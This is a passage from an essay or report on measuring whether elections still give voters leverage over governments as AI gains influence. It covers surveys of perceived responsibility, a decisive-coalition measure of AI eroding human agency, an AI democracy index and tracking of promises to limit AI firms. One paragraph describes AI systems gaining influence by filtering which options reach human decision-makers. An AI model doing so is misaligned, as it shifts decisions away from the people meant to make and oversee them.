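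A third addition would compare how much responsibility voters think the government has with how much it actually has. A survey could ask people how different unemployment or prices would be if the opposition had governed for the past four years. If voters on average said that growth would have differed by one point, and the best estimate was 0.1 points, they would be overestimating the difference tenfold. The three premises predict that this gap would widen over time while the defeat rate stayed the same.

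The survey half of this measure is cheap, and 1,000 respondents in each country would be enough to follow changes from year to year. The wording of the questions would have to stay the same, because it strongly affected answers about data centers in 2026. The other half relies on uncertain estimates of the control share. Researchers would therefore see a change in voters' beliefs years before they could tell whether those beliefs had become more accurate.

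Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, propose to measure who makes decisions instead of what results from them. They point out that there is no widely accepted measure of AI's effect on human decision-making. Their measures are based on decisive coalitions, groups whose members can settle a decision if they agree. In a five-member commission that decides by majority, any three members form a decisive coalition, and there are ten such groups of three. If AI systems took two of the seats, only one of the ten would consist entirely of people.

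AI could also gain influence without having a vote, by choosing which options reach the people who decide. Moon and Boudreaux recommend tracking all of this over time and setting a minimum level of human participation in areas such as democratic government and the military.

Their measures could warn of a problem before it affected any election, but researchers would have to apply them to what happens between elections, because in the election itself every decisive coalition consists of human voters, however little the winner can do. Another measure, suggested in RAND's interview, is how often people override AI recommendations. That count would be as ambiguous as a defeat rate, because officials who never override a system may have found it reliable or may have stopped checking.

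*AI amplified democratic backsliding* similarly argues that early warnings are needed because existing democracy indices register only threats that have already materialized, when the damage may be hard to reverse. Its alternative index covers 27 countries and combines 29 indicators related to AI with 88 indicators of democracy's general health. Such an index can respond quickly, but nobody can yet check whether a bad score predicts a loss of leverage.

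A more concrete test is whether election winners impose the limits on firms that they promised. This would help with the case that the control share misses, in which a government has the power to regulate but doesn't use it. Researchers would record each promise before the winner took office, in terms specific enough to check, and later note whether the winner kept it, tried and failed, or dropped it. Schneider and Thomson's work on more than 7,000 promises shows this can be done on a large scale.

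Measuring the share of promises kept requires fewer elections than measuring the turnover effect, because one election can produce several promises. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% of promises kept to 50%, researchers would need about 390 promises from each period if the promises were independent. They would need somewhat more in practice, because promises by the same government tend to succeed or fail together. Few politicians had promised limits on AI companies before 2026, so there are few earlier promises on that subject to compare with.

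The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia will be among the first cases. Researchers would have to track results as well as promises, because a governor could stop every new data center in the state and still do little about voters' bills.
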